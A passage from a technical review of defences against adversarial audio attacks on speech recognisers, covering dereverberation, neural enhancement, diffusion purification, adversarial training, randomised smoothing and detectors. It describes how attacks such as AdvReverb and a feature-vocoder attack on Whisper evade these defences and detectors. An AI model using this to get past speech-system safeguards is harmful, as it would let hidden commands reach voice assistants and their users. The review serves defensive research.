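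Some of the loss of accuracy on ordinary speech may come from how Chen and colleagues set up the test. They treat Dompteur as a filter and do not mention retraining the recogniser on filtered speech, a central part of the original design. A retrained recogniser would probably handle ordinary speech better, but it is unknown whether it would also resist AdvReverb better.

Dompteur did make the adaptive attacks easier to notice. Chen and colleagues also adapted an additive attack that hides its noise by psychoacoustic masking, and its success rate recovered to 92–100%. However, listeners' equal error rate in telling it from clean recordings fell from 0.28 to 0.07. For AdvReverb, the equal error rate fell only from 0.37 to 0.22, so the defence exposes added noise much more reliably than altered reverberation.

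### Removing the room

Dereverberation seems a more natural defence against an attack that imitates a room. Weighted prediction error (WPE), a standard method, uses the fact that late reverberation consists of delayed copies of earlier speech, and can therefore be predicted from it. In each frequency band, it subtracts a weighted sum of past frames from the current one:

D(t, f) = Y(t, f) − Σₖ g(k, f) Y(t − k, f), for k = Δ, …, Δ + K − 1

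Y is the recording, D is the cleaned speech and t is the frame number. WPE chooses the weights g that minimise the energy in D, with each frame's energy divided by an estimate of the speech's loudness in that frame so that loud vowels don't dominate. The delay Δ, often about three frames, stops WPE from removing the natural continuity of speech.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment testing WPE, or any other dereverberation method, against an optimised time-varying filter in speech recognition. WPE's design suggests that it would struggle against filters with short responses. With a new frame every 8 milliseconds, a delay of three frames is 24 milliseconds. The frame-by-frame filter of O'Reilly, Awasthi and colleagues has a response of about 16 milliseconds, so WPE would leave most of it in place.

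AdvReverb's responses are long enough for WPE to act on, and they differ from natural ones mostly in the late part, which WPE is designed to remove. But standard WPE estimates one set of weights for the whole recording, while AdvReverb changes its response about five times a second. If WPE uses ten past frames in each band, it can estimate the ten weights from 1,250 frames in a ten-second recording, but from only 25 in a 0.2-second segment. A tracking version gradually discounts older frames, but if its memory lasts one second, it still averages over about five of AdvReverb's responses.

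However, a defence only has to disturb the attack enough to break it, not restore the original speech. Even a poor estimate of the room might be enough against an attack that was not designed to withstand it. An adaptive attacker could include WPE in the search, since all its steps are differentiable. The closest experiment, Wang and colleagues' test of voice-cloning protection, does not settle the question because that protection did not rely on reverberation alone.

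### Cleaning up the speech with a neural network

Neural speech enhancers are trained on pairs of noisy and clean recordings to output the clean version. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) studied Demucs, FullSubNet+, FRCRN and MP-SENet. Only Demucs is designed to remove reverberation. The other three are designed to output the speech as it sounded in the room, so they are not meant to undo a filter that resembles a room's effect on sound.

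Demucs is also the only enhancer in these experiments that has been tested against a time-varying filter. It did almost nothing to undo VoiceBlock, even though that attack was not designed to withstand it, but the test measured speaker recognition, not transcription.

Attackers can also target the enhancer itself. Schwarzer and colleagues added noise, well below the masking threshold, that made all four enhancers output gibberish, although FullSubNet+ was partly protected because its gradients became too large to use. In a listening study covering three of the enhancers, fifteen audio and multimedia researchers could understand the attacked recordings reasonably well before enhancement but almost nothing afterwards. When they had to match a clip to either the clean or the attacked version, they were right 59% of the time, which did not differ significantly from guessing. Adding random noise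 before enhancement gave partial protection, but only at levels that also harmed normal performance.

Diffusion purification works differently. AudioPure, the method in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023), first adds a small amount of random noise to cover the attack. A diffusion model trained on speech then removes noise step by step until clean speech remains. The first stage computes

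x′ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

where x is the recording, ε is random noise and a is slightly below 1. A smaller a covers more of the attack but also more of the speech.

*Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes AudioPure as a method for single-word commands and WavePurifier as a later extension to longer utterances. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) describes two newer variants. One chooses the amount of noise separately for each recording, and the other adds no noise but needs a large collection of attacks for training. According to *De-AntiFake* (2025), most purification methods tend to keep only coarse features of the speech, so they can distort the voice even when a recogniser gets the words right.

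How well the first stage works depends on the strength of the attack. If the random noise is 20 dB below the speech, an additive perturbation with an SNR of 35 dB is 15 dB weaker than the noise, which covers it well. AdvReverb's SNR against the dry speech is below −4 dB, so its change to the waveform is more than 24 dB stronger than the noise. Even against ordinary reverberant speech, its SNR is 18.7 dB, which makes the change slightly stronger than the noise. Purification would then depend on the second stage, in which the diffusion model has to remove the reverberation. A model trained only on dry speech might do so, but one trained on recordings from real rooms might keep it.

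### Training on altered speech

Training can also make the recogniser more tolerant. Training on reverberant data reduced the WER of Kingsbury and Morgan's recogniser in an artificial hallway, and Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues made a sound classifier more robust by retraining it on examples passed through their fixed filter. Nobody appears to have tested whether training on moving talkers protects a recogniser from an optimised changing filter. It may not, because training on random rooms and paths mainly improves average performance and an attacker searches for the worst case.

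Adversarial training addresses the worst case by generating attacks during training and teaching the recogniser the correct transcript for each. Chen and colleagues consider it promising against AdvReverb but did not try it. They object that it requires generating attacks and retraining the model, and that an attacker could adapt again. At 3,000 steps per attack, attacking 10,000 training utterances once each would take 30 million runs of the recogniser, so a defender would probably have to use a much shorter search.

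*Beyond Waveform Robustness* shows that training on one kind of change can protect poorly against another. Its feature-vocoder attack rebuilds the speech from altered features instead of adding noise or applying a filter. The table gives the WER of Whisper small on LibriSpeech under this attack and two older ones: PGD, which adds noise, and Muting Whisper, which plays a silencing sound before the speech.

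| Defence | No attack | PGD | Muting Whisper | Feature-vocoder attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75% | 61.06% | 99.52% | 75.43% |
| Low-pass filter | 6.45% | 16.28% | 7.52% | 68.39% |
| WaveGuard (audio transformations) | 6.76% | 15.47% | 7.62% | 57.03% |
| AudioPure | 6.17% | 8.38% | 6.80% | 70.86% |
| Adversarial training | 5.72% | 8.69% | 6.11% | 71.26% |

Every defence tested greatly weakened the two older attacks but worsened results on clean speech by one or two percentage points. None did much against the feature-vocoder attack, which still caused errors in more than half of the words. Three other forms of adversarial training gave similar WERs, between 67% and 71%. Ten volunteers understood the attacked speech well, transcribing it with a WER of only 5.47%. The studies of AdvReverb and VoiceBlock did not include such a test.

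The search for the feature-vocoder attack used only the undefended Whisper small, so the attack got past these defences without being adapted to them. The older attacks were not adapted either, so their low success rates probably make the defences look stronger than they are. In the Dompteur test, an additive attack's success rate fell to zero, then recovered almost completely when the attack was adapted to the defence.

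The loss of accuracy on clean speech may also depend on the language. In the same study's Mandarin test, AudioPure raised the error rate on unattacked speech from 6.29% to 27.67%. But with the same defence, the error rate under the Muting Whisper attack was only 5.96%. An attack should not improve a transcript this much, so the 27.67% figure may be a mistake.

A time-varying filter has less freedom than a vocoder, but it can also change the waveform a great deal without adding noise. A defence's success against PGD is therefore poor evidence that it would stop a filter attack.

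### How much it helps to know the attack

A defender who knows what kind of change to expect can train a network to reverse it. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations*, a different group from the one behind AdvReverb, measured the benefit for additive attacks that hide a speaker's identity. In one set of tests, a neural network generated the perturbation in a single pass. The equal error rate here is that of a speaker-verification system, so a high value means that the identity is well hidden. The figures are for male speakers, and the SNR compares each recording with the original:

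| Defence | SNR | Equal error rate | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4 dB | 18.6% | 6.94% |
| Random noise | 24.1 dB | 4.9% | 5.01% |
| Denoiser trained on ordinary noise | 32.4 dB | 18.1% | 5.26% |
| Denoiser trained on examples of the attack | 40.0 dB | 1.3% | 4.46% |
| Remover with the same design as the attacking network | 42.6 dB | 1.2% | 4.12% |
| Remover trained together with the attacking network | 50.3 dB | 1.2% | 4.08% |
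| Original speech, no attack | – | 1.2% | 4.08% |

A denoiser trained on ordinary noise barely helped to recover the speaker's identity, but the same type of network worked well when trained on examples of the attack. Adding random noise moved the waveform further from the original and still revealed most of the speakers' identities, so a defender can stop an attack from working without removing its changes to the audio.

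The almost perfect result in the second-to-last row requires the attacker's cooperation, because the two networks were trained together. Joint training might suit someone who wants friends to be able to restore a protected voice, but a hostile attacker would not help train the remover.

Training a denoiser on examples of the attack helped much less when the attacker optimised each recording separately by gradient steps. That attack raised the equal error rate to 56.7%, and the denoiser reduced it only to 30.7%. Perturbations found by a separate search for each recording probably contain fewer regularities that a denoiser can learn than perturbations generated by a network.

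If the same holds for filters, VoiceBlock should be easier to reverse than AdvReverb, since a network chooses VoiceBlock's filters while AdvReverb runs a new search for every recording. VoiceBlock's weakness when the surveillance system had filtered examples of each voice fits this prediction, but nobody has trained a network to remove either kind of filter. The study reports the WER only for attacked speech after processing, so it does not show how much these methods would worsen recognition of clean recordings. AAC compression, for instance, raised the WER of the gradient-based attacks from 4.82% to 5.53%, and a generative network raised it to 8.75%.

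### Why a guarantee for small changes does not cover a filter

The defences so far rest on experiments, which a better attack may overturn. Randomised smoothing instead gives a mathematical guarantee. The defender adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the model on each copy and takes the most common answer. If this answer has probability p under noise with standard deviation σ, no added perturbation with an L2 norm below

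R = σ · z(p)

can change the result. Here z(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p, and z(0.999) is about 3.1.

Voting is harder for a recogniser than for a classifier with a few labels, because the recogniser may output a slightly different sentence for each noisy copy. Olivier and Raj adapted the method to this problem in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021).

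A worked example shows how small the guaranteed region is. Take four seconds of speech, or 64,000 samples, and measure everything in units of the speech's average (root-mean-square) amplitude. The norm of the speech is then √64,000, or about 253. If the random noise is 20 dB below the speech, σ is 0.1, and with p = 0.999 the radius R is 0.31. A perturbation of this size has an SNR of about 58 dB. The changes made by actual attacks are much larger:

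| Change to the speech | Norm | Multiple of R |
|---|---|---|
| Additive attack at 35 dB | 4.5 | 15 |
| AdvReverb, compared with ordinary reverberant speech (18.7 dB) | 29 | 95 |
| AdvReverb, compared with dry speech (−4 dB) | 401 | 1,300 |
| Turning the volume down by 1 dB | 28 | 89 |

Even a faint additive attack can lie outside the guarantee, and AdvReverb is far beyond it. To extend the radius to AdvReverb, a defender would have to add noise with about 130 times the amplitude of the speech for a dry original, or nearly ten times for a reverberant one. The smoothed recogniser might still work, and it would almost certainly cope with the lower volume, but the guarantee doesn't cover changes this large. It is based on the distance between waveforms, and filters can change a waveform greatly with little effect on how it sounds.

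A guarantee for filters would have to measure changes to the filter instead. A defender could randomly vary the gain in each frequency band and take a vote over the results. On a logarithmic scale, the attacker's gains add to the random ones just as an additive perturbation adds to noise, so the same formula applies with σ in decibels. If σ is 3 dB and p is 0.999, the radius is 9.3 dB. A fixed filter that shifts each of 64 bands by 1 dB has a norm of √64 = 8 dB, which is within the radius. If the filter can choose a new 1 dB shift in each band 16 times a second, the norm reaches √(64 × 16) = 32 dB within one second, which is outside the radius. A guarantee of this kind is therefore much harder to obtain for filters that change over time. The calculation ignores long echoes, which mix neighbouring frames and do not act as simple gains.

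### Looking for signs of an attack

A detector tries to reject suspicious recordings rather than modify the speech. Many detectors test a recording by changing it slightly and running the recogniser again, since the output should stay nearly the same for ordinary speech but may change a lot for an attack.

Chen and colleagues tested a 2020 detector of this type against AdvReverb. The detector convolves each recording with four random room responses and adds random noise to the silent parts, then compares the recogniser's internal scores before and after these changes. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the detector gives a random attack a higher suspicion score than a random clean recording. An AUC of 1 means perfect detection, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

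| Task | AUC, original attack | AUC, adaptive attack | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 0.95 | 0.73 | 98% |
| Keyword spotting | 0.94 | 0.71 | 85% |
| Speaker identification | 0.91 | 0.55 | 79% |

The adaptive attack includes the detector's noise and reverberation in its search and is designed to keep the scores stable. For speech recognition, it still produced the chosen command in 98% of cases. This success rate counts only the recogniser's output, so it does not measure how many attacks also escaped detection.

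An AUC of 0.73 is worse in practice than it may seem, because a voice assistant can't reject many genuine users. If the detector's scores for clean and attacked recordings follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that rejects 1% of clean recordings would catch about 50% of attacks at an AUC of 0.95 but only 7% at 0.73. Chen and colleagues do not say whether the clean recordings in this test were already reverberant. If they were not, the same cut-off might reject more than 1% of genuine users who speak in echoing rooms.

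The high AUC for the original attack also suggests that a second room easily disrupts AdvReverb, which would be a problem for anyone playing it through a loudspeaker. The adaptive version seems more stable. It may also sound worse, as the version adapted to Dompteur did, but nobody tested it with listeners.

Tao, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FIRM*, turned a changing filter into a defence. Their detector transcribes each recording twice, once directly and once after a random filter, and raises an alarm if the two transcripts differ too much. For every output sample, the filter draws five new positive weights that add up to 1:

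y(n) = c₀x(n) + c₁x(n − 1) + c₂x(n − 2) + c₃y(n − 1) + c₄y(n − 2)

The defence's filter averages nearby samples, which weakens high frequencies in a way the attacker cannot predict. Ordinary speech is still transcribed fairly well after filtering. In one example, "the less leisure" became "the left leisure" and the rest of the sentence stayed the same. The user still gets the transcript of the unfiltered recording, so the drawbacks are the extra computing and the false alarms, which affected up to 6% of clean recordings in the main tests.

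Tao and colleagues compared the random filter with a fixed one on two older recognisers, DeepSpeech and Lingvo. Against adaptive additive attacks, the fixed filter's AUC fell to between 0.62 and 0.76, while the random filter's stayed above 0.96. They had to approximate the random filter in the attack because the exact calculation required too much computation, and they acknowledge that a better approximation might evade the defence.

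FIRM has not been tested against a filter attack. Chen and colleagues tested a detector whose random room responses were also unpredictable, and AdvReverb adapted to them by searching over similar random changes. FIRM's results on additive attacks may therefore overstate how well it would detect an attack like AdvReverb.

A defender can also compare transcripts from different recognisers, because an attack optimised on one often fails on another. But the feature-vocoder attack, optimised only on Whisper small, gave Whisper large a WER of 52.96% and a recogniser based on wav2vec 2.0 a WER of 42.12%. The transcripts might still disagree, which would reveal the attack but not the correct words. AdvReverb's transfer between recognisers is untested.

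Liveness checks test whether a live person is speaking, regardless of the transcript. Some emit a signal and measure its reflections from the source of the speech, while others look for traces of a loudspeaker in the received sound. Chen and colleagues expect such checks to work against AdvReverb but did not test any. They note that the checks require extra equipment, such as several microphones. A liveness check would also reject harmless playback, including the voices of remote participants that reach a meeting-room microphone through a loudspeaker.

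These checks protect only a device that listens to a room. They do not help a platform that transcribes uploaded files, since there is no live speaker to check. They also would not stop a live person who talks through a tube or a device like EchoMask.
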